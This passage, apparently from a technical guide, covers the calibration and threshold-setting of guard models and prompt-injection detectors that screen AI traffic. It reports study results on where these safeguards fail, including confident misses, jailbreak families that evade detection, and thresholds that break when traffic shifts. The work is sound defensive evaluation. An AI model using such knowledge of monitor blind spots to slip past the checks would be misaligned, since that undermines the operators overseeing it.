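Matched pairs can also reveal weaknesses hidden by a high average score. In a second *SkillScreen* test, with skills from sources absent from the training data, 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills shared a template and differed only in their commands, which checked free disk space in the harmless skills and deleted files in the malicious ones. At a threshold of 0.5, every training run of *SkillScreen* flagged all 180. GPT-5.5, which had lower average precision on the main test, flagged none of the harmless skills.

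## What fails when scores are poorly calibrated, and what can be repaired?

A gate's scores can be finely graded and rank prompts well, yet still be very inaccurate estimates of how likely each prompt is to be harmful. Poor calibration has little effect on a threshold set on labelled data, but it makes the scores less reliable for most other uses.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 labelled prompts, 104 of them harmful, and sorts them into three bins by score.

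| Score range | Prompts | Average score | Harmful prompts | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.25 | 800 | 0.05 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 100 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of harmful prompts on the vertical axis. A calibrated gate's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the scores overstate the risk.

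The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of these gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share harmful}_b\bigr|$$

In the example it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.081, or 8.1%. Studies of guard models often bin by confidence in the verdict instead. A score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence in "safe", and the developer compares that confidence with the share of such verdicts that are correct. Either way, the result depends on how the bins are drawn, because overestimates and underestimates within one bin cancel out.

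The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a harmful prompt, 0 for a harmless one). If every prompt in the example had its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.085. Replacing the scores with the observed shares (0.03, 0.20 and 0.60) would cut the ECE to zero on these prompts, but the Brier score only to 0.063. Relabelling the scores cannot remove the remaining uncertainty, because harmful and harmless prompts still share each value.

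A third measure, negative log-likelihood, penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. It averages −ln of the probability given to the correct label. A harmful prompt scored 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum before averaging, and one scored 0.001 adds 6.9. The Brier score penalizes those two mistakes almost equally (0.81 and 0.998).

### Ranking and calibration are separate

A gate that scored every harmful prompt 0.02 and every harmless one 0.01 would have a perfect AUPRC of 1, and a threshold of 0.015 would catch every harmful prompt with no false alarms. But the scores would be badly wrong as probabilities, since a prompt scored 0.02 would be certain to be harmful.

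The opposite case is a gate that gives every prompt in the example the same score, the prevalence of 0.104. Its ECE is zero, but it cannot rank prompts at all. The Brier score reflects this failure better than ECE does, giving the gate 0.093, slightly worse than the overconfident gate's 0.085. When harm is rare, however, even the Brier score barely distinguishes a constant gate from one that ranks perfectly but outputs meaningless probabilities. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the constant gate would score 0.00498 and the perfect ranker 0.00490.

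### What an operator loses, and what survives

Poor calibration first breaks the rule that sets the flagging threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags every prompt with at least a 2% chance of being harmful. Suppose that only 0.1% of the prompts a gate scores 0.02 are harmful. Flagging 1,000 of them prevents one miss, which is as bad as 50 false alarms, but causes 999 false alarms. An operator who applies the rule correctly therefore does about 20 times as much harm as good by flagging these prompts.

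Poor calibration can also put a review queue in the wrong order. If one gate screens for one kind of harm, reviewers can still start with the highest scores, because they need only the ranking. But many queues mix harms of different severity, and these should be sorted by probability times severity. A prompt with a 0.60 chance of being harassment (severity 1) should wait behind one with a 0.05 chance of being a weapons request (severity 100). If the weapons score is ten times too high, the real chance is 0.005 and the harassment prompt should come first. Poor calibration also distorts staffing estimates. If the 5,465 prompts flagged in the worked example had an average score of 0.95, a manager might expect about 5,190 harmful ones but would find 490.

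Deferring uncertain cases to a second check relies on the gate giving uncertain scores when it is wrong, but many gates give confident ones. Averaging classifiers' scores is also risky, because an overconfident classifier dominates the average. Suppose one guard scores a prompt 0.99, although only 60% of the prompts it scores that way are harmful, and a calibrated guard scores it 0.20. The average is about 0.60, but correcting the first score to 0.60 lowers the average to 0.40. Anthropic's cascade avoids this problem by using labelled data to choose the weights for its two scores.

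A threshold set on labelled data still works when scores are poorly calibrated, because meeting a recall floor or a false-positive budget depends only on the order of the scores. Some companies set thresholds this way. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a model for screening online content, argues that deployment needs a good ranking, not a calibrated probability. Its developers fit a separate threshold to each model's scores. LinkedIn's *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) uses the same two-token formula as many guards, with "yes" and "no", and warns that normalising the two probabilities doesn't calibrate them. Its developers set the threshold on validation data.

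*FlexGuard* (2026) offers two ways to set a threshold on its risk scores, which run from 0 to 100. An operator with no labelled data can use preset thresholds of 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose moderation. An operator with a small labelled set can try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1 or another chosen measure. The presets depend on a score indicating the same level of risk on new material. Searching for a threshold avoids that assumption and requires only that the labelled examples be representative.

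### How well calibrated are guard models?

The first broad test, Liu, Huang and colleagues' *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (October 2024), measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. For the six models that could classify prompts, average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0% across all nine. Most of the verdicts the paper plots for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, and many of those verdicts were wrong.

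A single guard's calibration can vary widely between sets of prompts, which an average doesn't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set and 33.8% on another, so an operator who checked it only on the first would have greatly underestimated its error on the second.

On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Most of that calibration error must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and under the paper's definition of ECE, overconfidence can't add more than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence therefore accounts for at least 21 of the 35 points. It is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it would send many correct verdicts to a needless second check.

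These models are now old, but newer ones can also rank prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared twelve guards with their own LLaDA-Guard, described earlier, which scores prompts without a verdict token. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average AUPRC, 0.941, but an ECE of 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard had a slightly lower AUPRC, 0.927, and the lowest ECE, 8.8%. Of the guards selected below, the ones that ranked ToxicChat prompts best were the worst calibrated on them.

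| Guard model | AUPRC on ToxicChat | ECE on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.905 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.898 | 12.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.845 | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.800 | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.637 | 4.2% |

Qwen3Guard is a good starting point for an operator who sets the threshold on labelled data, regardless of its ECE. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma 9B are better candidates for an operator who wants to apply the cost rule directly. ShieldGemma 27B's low ECE is not very informative, because about 93% of ToxicChat prompts are harmless and a guard that rates nearly everything safe will be close to right on average.

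Lek and colleagues also found that some guards with similar ECEs differ greatly in how badly they err. Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, a little better than Qwen3Guard 8B, but its negative log-likelihood was 1.69, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 must have given some correct labels a probability close to zero. When they revealed prompts to the guards a piece at a time, several guards' scores jumped from low to near-certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, even when the rest of the prompt made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually.

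LLaDA-Guard's improved calibration may be due partly to its training data or underlying model rather than its unusual scoring method. When Lek and colleagues asked the same model for a direct verdict instead, its average AUPRC over five test sets fell from 0.916 to 0.889. They report no ECE for that version, so we can't tell how much the scoring method improved calibration.

The two studies also report different ECEs for the same guards. For WildGuard on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report 19.8% and Lek and colleagues report 8.0%. Differences in instructions, scoring or binning could account for this, so an ECE from one paper is a poor benchmark for an ECE from another.

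### Misses that look safe

For a high-recall gate, the errors that matter most are harmful prompts with scores near zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) looked for these errors in three prompt-injection detectors: both versions of Prompt Guard 2 and one from ProtectAI. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in an ordinary test set, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses to average.

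Part of that result follows from the thresholds, which were only 0.004 to 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack must score below 0.004, so the detector's confidence in "harmless" must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and checked how far below the thresholds the misses fell. Their average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, or 2 to 30 times lower than the thresholds. Some misses were therefore far below the threshold, while others were fairly close to being caught.

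A standard calibration check can miss large errors on attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 on 838 documents, 60 of which contained a scam or misinformation planted as an instruction. When Biswas compared the scores for those 60 attacks alone with 1, the error was 0.907.

The dilution is a matter of arithmetic. Take *N* prompts, *m* of which are harmful but have scores near zero. Let bin *b* hold *n_b* prompts, including *m_b* of these misses. If the misses had been harmless, the share harmful in that bin would be lower by *m_b*/*n_b*, so they can change the bin's gap by no more than that. ECE weights the gap by *n_b*/*N*, and the total effect is at most

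$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \times \frac{m_b}{n_b} = \frac{m}{N}$$

In the worked example, the ten misses among 100,000 prompts can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the ECE. A gate that scored every prompt zero would miss all 500 harmful prompts but have an ECE of only 0.5%. The scores for Biswas's 60 attacks were 0.907 below 1 on average. Averaged over the 838 documents, that shortfall is 0.065, about the size of the entire pooled error.

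The 0.907 shows that attacks scored only 0.093 on average. It is not really a measure of calibration, because a detector that scored all 838 documents 0.072, the prevalence of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated and still get 0.928 on the attacks alone. With an average of 0.093, at most 11 of the 60 attacks can have scored 0.5 or more, so a default threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 49. The threshold of 0.004, set on labelled prompts, caught 47 of the 60 but also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. Scores that are very poor as probabilities can therefore still be useful for detection, even with a threshold set on rather different data.

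Biswas argues that deferring uncertain cases can't recover confident misses, because the detector never marks them as uncertain. That is right if "uncertain" means a score near 0.5, but less clear if it means a score just below a low threshold. The 13 attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed in this test had an average score of about 0.002, half the threshold, so the range from 0.001 to 0.004 might contain many of them. It might also contain a large share of the harmless documents. Biswas did not test deferring cases in this range.

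### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest repairs leave the guard alone and convert its scores into better probabilities. Several of them are the same formula with different settings. They take the logit of the score *s*, multiply it by a slope *a*, add a shift *b*, and convert back:

$$\text{new score} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number *T* fitted on labelled data, so *a* is 1/*T* and *b* is zero. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.969 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays the same for any *T*. Low scores rise towards 0.5, so 0.05 becomes 0.19. This may be the wrong correction when nearly all low-scoring prompts are harmless.

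Platt scaling fits both the slope and the shift. In the example with three bins, a slope of 0.66 and a shift of −1.5 turn the average scores of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 into 0.03, 0.18 and 0.61, close to the observed 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it would leave the middle bin at 0.50. The guide *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the scores of LAYA, the encoder from the prompt-and-response comparison. LAYA's median confidence for decisions with many options was 0.999, and the fitted slope of 0.25 and shift of −0.45 lower that to 0.78.

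As long as the slope is positive, the formula keeps the prompts in the same order and tied prompts stay tied, so AUPRC and AUROC can't change. *CaliPPer* (2026), which describes a method for recalibrating predictions of molecular binding, notes this limit for Platt scaling. An operator who sets the threshold on labelled data has the same choice of operating points before and after applying the formula.

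Isotonic regression is more flexible. As *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) explains, it assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups of prompts, in order of score, are 5%, 20%, 15% and 60% harmful. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two and gives both 17.5%. Their prompts now have the same score, so an operator can no longer set a threshold between the two groups. The operator can easily avoid this by keeping the raw score for setting the threshold and using the rescaled one only as a probability.

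In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested these repairs on three email filters that had to keep false alarms to 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both general language models, returned only 11 and 10 distinct scores, respectively. The third filter, a fine-tuned BERT encoder, returned 1,176.

| Filter and method | Recall | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude, raw scores | 93.8% | 4.0% |
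| Claude, temperature scaling | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude, isotonic regression | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude, conformal threshold | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, raw scores | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o, conformal threshold | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| BERT, raw scores | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT, isotonic regression | 99.7% | 1.3% |
| BERT, conformal threshold | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Rescaling Claude's scores changed nothing, because the threshold always fell between the same two values. Isotonic regression pushed BERT's false-positive rate over the limit, probably because it merged some scores into ties. The conformal method, which ranks each email against 2,000 legitimate ones, kept the false-positive rates of all three filters within the limit without calibrated probabilities.

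The conformal method's advantage over the raw threshold may come more from how it counts tied scores than from its theory. The raw threshold for Claude was set using 1,705 legitimate emails, enough that chance would rarely move a 1% false-positive rate by more than half a point. The actual rate was 4.0%, which suggests that the raw method placed the threshold at a tied score and flagged every email with that score. The conformal method counts tied legitimate emails as false positives when it sets the threshold. Bista and colleagues accept that a well-placed raw threshold would give the same result. They improved GPT-4o more by making its scores finer. Averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate still about 0.5%.

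Rescaling can barely improve scores that have collapsed to 0 and 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, distinguishes this collapse from ordinary overconfidence and notes that rescaling cannot recover information the scores no longer contain.

### Why a correction may not travel

Fitting a slope or shift requires labelled prompts like those the gate will receive, and Liu and colleagues showed how much less calibration improves without them. They fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. For the original Llama Guard, this reduced the ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but only from 28.6% to 26.0% on the WildGuard test prompts. Averaged over all seven prompt benchmarks, no guard improved by more than about two points. A single temperature can work well on a better-behaved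 guard, as in Na's test of ResponseGuard.

Contextual calibration uses no labelled prompts. The developer gives the guard a blank prompt, treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias, and divides it out. In the formula, the slope is 1 and the shift comes from the blank prompt. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards by at most three percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

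WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which seems reasonable. Contextual calibration treats this as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, so a prompt scored 0.01 ends up at 0.67. The ECE fell almost to zero on two test sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. On real traffic, the same correction would make WildGuard rate many harmless prompts as probably harmful.

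Batch calibration replaces the blank prompt's score with the average score of a batch of unlabelled prompts. In effect, it assumes that a batch should be balanced between the labels. If 99.5% of traffic is harmless, a low average score is correct, and adjusting for it would wrongly inflate every score. In tests by Liu and colleagues, batch calibration worsened the average ECE on prompts for all six guards.

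Calibration is harder to check for high-recall gates because the scores that matter are low. To check that prompts scored about 0.02 really are harmful 2% of the time, a developer might label 1,000 of them. Even with perfect calibration, chance would put the number of harmful ones anywhere from about 12 to 29. The same number of labels would give a far more precise estimate, in relative terms, of a probability near 0.5. For a cost rule with a threshold of 0.02, a good overall ECE is therefore little evidence that scores near the threshold are well calibrated, and the developer has to label prompts at the bottom of the score range.

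### Training a new score

If a classifier ranks prompts poorly, the developer needs new information, because rescaling the scores won't fix their order. One option is to train a small classifier, or head, on a language model's internal activations. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared such a head with a method that reuses the model's output logits. On ToxicChat, the head reached an AUPRC of 0.898 and the logit method reached 0.829. Since rescaling can't change AUPRC, the gain must come from information that the logit method did not use.

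A better ranking doesn't guarantee better probabilities, as the high ECE of Alves and Vermeersch's otherwise useful classifier showed.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, trained a head for both purposes. They started with the smallest Qwen3Guard and 1,000 safety cases, each of which they presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and the log of an AI agent. Part of the training compares the guard's confidence *c* on one form with *r*, the average probability it gives the correct label on the other forms of the same case:

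$$\text{penalty} = \lambda_{\text{over}} \max(0,\, c - r - \delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}} \max(0,\, r - c - \delta_-)^2$$

The two δ terms are small tolerances. If the guard is 95% confident about the prompt but assigns the correct label an average probability of only 60% elsewhere, the first term penalises the excess. Pham and colleagues gave overconfidence the larger weight, arguing that a second check can deal with an overcautious guard.

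On three benchmarks of agent logs and custom policies, in formats absent from the training data, ECE fell by an average of 35 points and F1 rose by 45. A rise that large mostly reflects the original guard's inability to handle those formats. On ordinary prompts and responses, which it could already handle, ECE improved by 0.04 points and F1 fell by 0.35. *UniGuard* is therefore promising for a gate that must also read agent logs, but there is no sign that it repairs the scores of an ordinary prompt gate.

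### A second model that predicts the guard's mistakes

Some guards return only a label, and others return confidence scores that operators can't trust. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model to predict whether each of the guard's decisions is correct, using the prompt and the decision but no score. The Microsoft researchers intended it for services whose privacy rules forbid people to read the traffic. They tested it on each of 13 datasets after training on the other 12.

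The most accurate predictor was usually GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions.

| Guard | Decisions correct | Correctness predicted by GPT-5.4, best version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% |

If an operator reversed every decision that GPT-5.4 called wrong, the resulting classifier would have exactly the accuracy in the last column. The method therefore amounts to having a stronger model check the guard's decisions. Faulkner and colleagues compare it with trusting every decision, but a comparison with GPT-5.4 classifying the prompts by itself would be more informative.

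GPT-5.4 returned only a verdict in these tests, so the researchers used smaller models to produce probabilities. Their best ECE was 0.206, from a Phi-4 model fine-tuned to predict the mistakes of gpt-oss-safeguard. That is poor calibration, but the model still ranked decisions usefully by reliability, with an AUROC of 0.78. The fifth of decisions it rated most reliable were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth it rated least reliable.

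The method has an advantage over deferring on the guard's own confidence, since a second model can flag a decision that the guard made with high confidence. It is still too weak for a high-recall gate. If the operator accepted a 10% error rate among the decisions left standing, the best predictors would leave only 24% to 36% of decisions standing, depending on the guard. On 100,000 prompts a day, at least 64,000 would need another check, compared with 5,465 for the gate in the worked example. The 10% also combines misses with false alarms, so it gives little information about recall.

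### The gate as a yes-or-no test

An operator can also ignore the score's size and treat the gate as a medical test that comes back positive or negative. All this requires is the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more often the gate flags a harmful prompt than a harmless one:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{flag}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.98}{0.05} = 19.6$$

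Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm before the test by this ratio, 19.6 for a flagged prompt. At 0.5% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 199, or 0.00503. After a flag they rise to 0.00503 × 19.6 = 0.0985. That is a probability of 9%, which matches the precision in the worked example. For a prompt that passes, the ratio is 0.02/0.95, or 0.021, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.01%.

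A gate with two thresholds can give three results, each with its own ratio. In the earlier two-threshold example, 300 of the 500 harmful prompts and 50 of the 99,500 harmless ones scored above the upper threshold. The last column of the table applies the same ratios to a service where 5% of prompts are harmful.

| Score | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm at 0.5% prevalence | Chance of harm at 5% prevalence |
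|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the upper threshold | 60% | 0.05% | 1,194 | 86% | 98% |
| Between the thresholds | 38% | 4.9% | 7.7 | 3.7% | 29% |
| Below the lower threshold | 2% | 95% | 0.021 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Counting labelled prompts in each band gives calibrated probabilities, whatever the gate's original scores. The operator can no longer distinguish between prompts in the same band, but gets a probability that can be used in the cost rule or a review queue. The ratios need enough labelled prompts, especially in the top band, where only one harmless prompt in 2,000 appears.

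The table also shows why a guard can be calibrated on a test set and far off in deployment. On the logit scale, Bayes' rule adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the logit of the prevalence. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's score to a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the operator should subtract 5.3 from the logit, which turns a score of 0.95 into a probability of about 9%. This shifts every logit by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

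Likelihood ratios also give a principled way to combine two classifiers. The second classifier in the earlier cascade had 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on flagged prompts, for a ratio of 47.5. Multiplying the odds of 0.0985 by 47.5 gives odds of 4.7, or 82% precision, the same as before. The second classifier's rates, and therefore its ratio, must be measured on prompts that the first classifier flagged.

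## Does a threshold still hold when traffic changes?

Operators choose a threshold using prompts they have collected and labelled, then apply it to new traffic. In that traffic, harmful prompts may be rarer, harmless ones may cover other subjects, and attackers may have changed their methods. The operator may also replace the classifier. Each of these changes affects recall, the false-positive rate and precision differently, and some changes are much easier to notice than others.

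### What each change moves

The next table keeps the threshold of the worked example fixed and changes one thing about the traffic at a time.

| Change | Recall | FPR | Precision | Flags a day | Misses a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98% | 5% | 9.0% | 5,465 | 10 |
| Harmful prompts become half as common | 98% | 5% | 4.7% | 5,233 | 5 |
| New harmless prompts double the FPR | 98% | 10% | 4.7% | 10,440 | 10 |
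| New harmful prompts halve recall | 49% | 5% | 4.7% | 5,220 | 255 |

Precision falls to 4.7% in all three cases, so an operator who tracks only precision can't tell them apart. The operator can recognize the change in harmless traffic because the number of flags nearly doubles. The other two cases look almost identical to the operator, since in both the gate flags a little over 5,200 prompts a day, of which 245 are harmful. In one case attackers are sending fewer harmful prompts, and in the other the gate is missing 255 harmful prompts a day.

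A change in prevalence alone is the least troublesome of the three because it doesn't affect recall or the FPR. A change in subject matter can affect either one separately. *PIDS-Bench* tested detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text with the threshold fixed at 0.5. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned encoder, caught at least 99% of the injections in the first three fields but only 43.5% in programming, where its FPR stayed at 2.9%. On legal text it caught 99.2% of injections but flagged an average of 25% of harmless passages, with large differences between training runs. A word-count classifier also flagged 25% of harmless legal passages, but it caught 92% of the injections in programming. An average F1 over the four fields would hide both DistilBERT's missed injections in programming and the false alarms on legal text.

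### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set thresholds on curated sets of instructions, because these are easy to obtain and almost certainly harmless. *Beyond AUROC* tested how such thresholds perform on prompts from real users. It ran four detectors that read a language model's internal state on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated instruction set, and then applied that threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat.

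MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the model. Two of the other detectors exceeded 5% on all four models, and the last did so on three. Each threshold was set on only 200 Dolly prompts, so some deviation was expected, but the team calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK's FPR was also lower when the team set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly, so sample size was not the main problem.

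MTK went over budget partly because its harmless reference prompts included some from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts scored especially low and pulled the threshold down. But a filter that measures how unusual a prompt's wording is, without using reference prompts, also went over budget on every model. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts and applied to another worked better, though not perfectly.

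If a gate passes flagged prompts to a second classifier, the error would mainly give that classifier more prompts to check. An FPR of 23.6%, MTK's rate with Llama 2, would raise the number of flags in the worked example from 5,465 a day to about 24,000. At the same rate, a gate that blocks outright would refuse nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

The team then reset the thresholds on real prompts and tested them on different real prompts. This brought MTK's false positive rate close to 5% again, but it also showed how many attacks the detector missed at that rate. The test covered twelve families of published jailbreaks.

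| Model protected by MTK | FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR after reset | Attacks caught after reset, average of families | Worst family: share caught | Worst family: AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 0.902 |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 0.918 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 10.8% | 0.925 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.850 |

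With the Dolly threshold, MTK had caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 and 93.3% on Llama 3. Much of that detection came from flagging far more than 5% of traffic. An operator who needs high recall might reasonably prefer the old threshold if the second stage can handle the flags.

A detector can score nearly every attack in a family above nearly every harmless prompt and still catch none of the attacks, if they cluster just below the threshold. In one family of attacks on Llama 2, the share caught went from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Lowering the threshold slightly would clearly be worth the extra false positives there, but neither an average over families nor that family's AUROC of 0.942 would show this.

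The problem extends beyond MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. With a stricter budget of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

Adding examples of a missed attack can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. On Llama 3, adding examples of one missed family to MTK's references and resetting the threshold raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples after an incident therefore has to measure detection of every family again.

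### Three ways to test a threshold before launch

An operator can find some of these problems in advance by testing on data from other sources. The simplest protocol is to choose one threshold and apply it unchanged to several outside test sets. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* did this with detectors ranging from word counts to fine-tuned encoders, choosing each threshold by macro-F1 on validation data.

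The best detector changed from one test set to another. DeBERTa did best on a broad mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, with a macro-F1 of 0.75. On a harder set, which paired injections with harmless prompts that used alarming words, a simple word-count classifier did best with 0.81, although it had scored only 0.60 on test prompts from its own training sources. The injections in the harder set probably had distinctive vocabulary, so the result is weak support for using word counts in a real gate.

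The validation set had 149 prompts, only 41 of them harmless, so the frozen thresholds were fragile even before traffic changed. The study measures recall at a 5% false positive rate (FPR) from each test set's own curve, which gives every detector the best threshold for that set in hindsight. Even so, DeBERTa's recall on the harder set averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across three versions of the training data. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, caught 0.29% of the injections in that set, or one in 339. On a larger and more conventional set, it had the best recall of the compared detectors at the same FPR. A new threshold could not fix LLM Guard's recall on the harder set without causing far more false alarms, because it scored too many harmless prompts above the attacks.

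Leaving one dataset out is a stricter test of the classifier itself than ordinary cross-validation. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats the process for each. In ordinary cross-validation, the developer splits every dataset between training and testing, so the classifier has already learned patterns specific to each one. Biswas cites work in which ordinary splits inflated AUROC by several points compared with leaving one dataset out.

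*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also tested two public injection detectors on a collection they were not fine-tuned for. Both use the same encoder, but they failed in opposite ways. One flagged just 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the plainly harmful requests and only 8% of the injections hidden in other content. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use a single threshold and hold datasets out. They evaluate their own detector, so the protocol is more useful than the rankings. They choose the threshold with the best F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%, then apply it to 16 public datasets totaling 12,111 prompts. They also calculate the threshold that would give the same FPR on each dataset separately. If these thresholds differ widely, the shared one must be too strict for some sources and too lax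 for others.

Operators would do well to copy that check, but it needs plenty of harmless prompts from each source. Some of the 16 datasets contain only attacks, so they can't be used for it. The deepset collection has 399 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms, and the threshold for that source depends on a handful of scores.

F1 can also make a threshold look more stable than it is. Goehausen and Sousa selected a separate threshold for each of five cross-validation folds and got values from 0.20 to 0.65, which they describe as tight clustering. F1 was almost the same in every fold, between 98.5% and 98.7%. But on the pooled data, switching from a threshold of 0.5 to the one for the 1% FPR limit lowered F1 only from 98.7% to 97.4%, while the FPR fell from 4.2% to 1.0%.

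Goehausen and Sousa compared their detector with a competitor by resetting their detector's threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false positive rate (FPR). They acknowledge that using the test prompts for this slightly inflates their detector's results. On one benchmark of role-play prompts, F1 was 74.6% with the threshold shared across datasets and 83.6% with the threshold reset to give an FPR of 7.9%. An operator who has no labels from a new source couldn't reset the threshold this way and would get the lower F1.

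### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A third protocol uses only harmless prompts, chosen because they resemble attacks. *PIDS-Bench* has 1,472 of them, all about subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. Of these, 872 come from public collections of instructions and conversations, and the benchmark's developers wrote the other 600.

Its best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in it, but it flagged 31.4% of the 872 public prompts about security and related topics. No threshold brought that rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more, and the lowest rate within that F1 limit averaged 22.6%. Few scores fell in the middle of the range, so moving the threshold there changed very little. In one training run, 63% of the full harmless set scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more.

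These prompts are a stress test, and 31.4% is not a forecast for ordinary traffic. An operator can turn it into one, because the overall FPR is an average over the kinds of harmless prompt, weighted by how common each is:

$$\text{FPR} = w \times 31.4\% + (1-w) \times 1.2\%$$

If 2% of harmless prompts resemble the security set, the FPR is about 1.8%. If the company sells the assistant to a security firm and that share rises to 20%, the FPR rises to 7.3%. It quadruples even though the gate's error rate on each kind of prompt stays the same. Recall is likewise an average over kinds of harmful prompt, so it falls when a badly detected attack makes up a larger share of them, even if nothing else changes.

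The developers tried to fix the false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts with alarming words to the training data. This cut the false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. If they had tested only on their own prompts, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. Developers should therefore get the hard harmless prompts for testing from a different source than the ones used for training.

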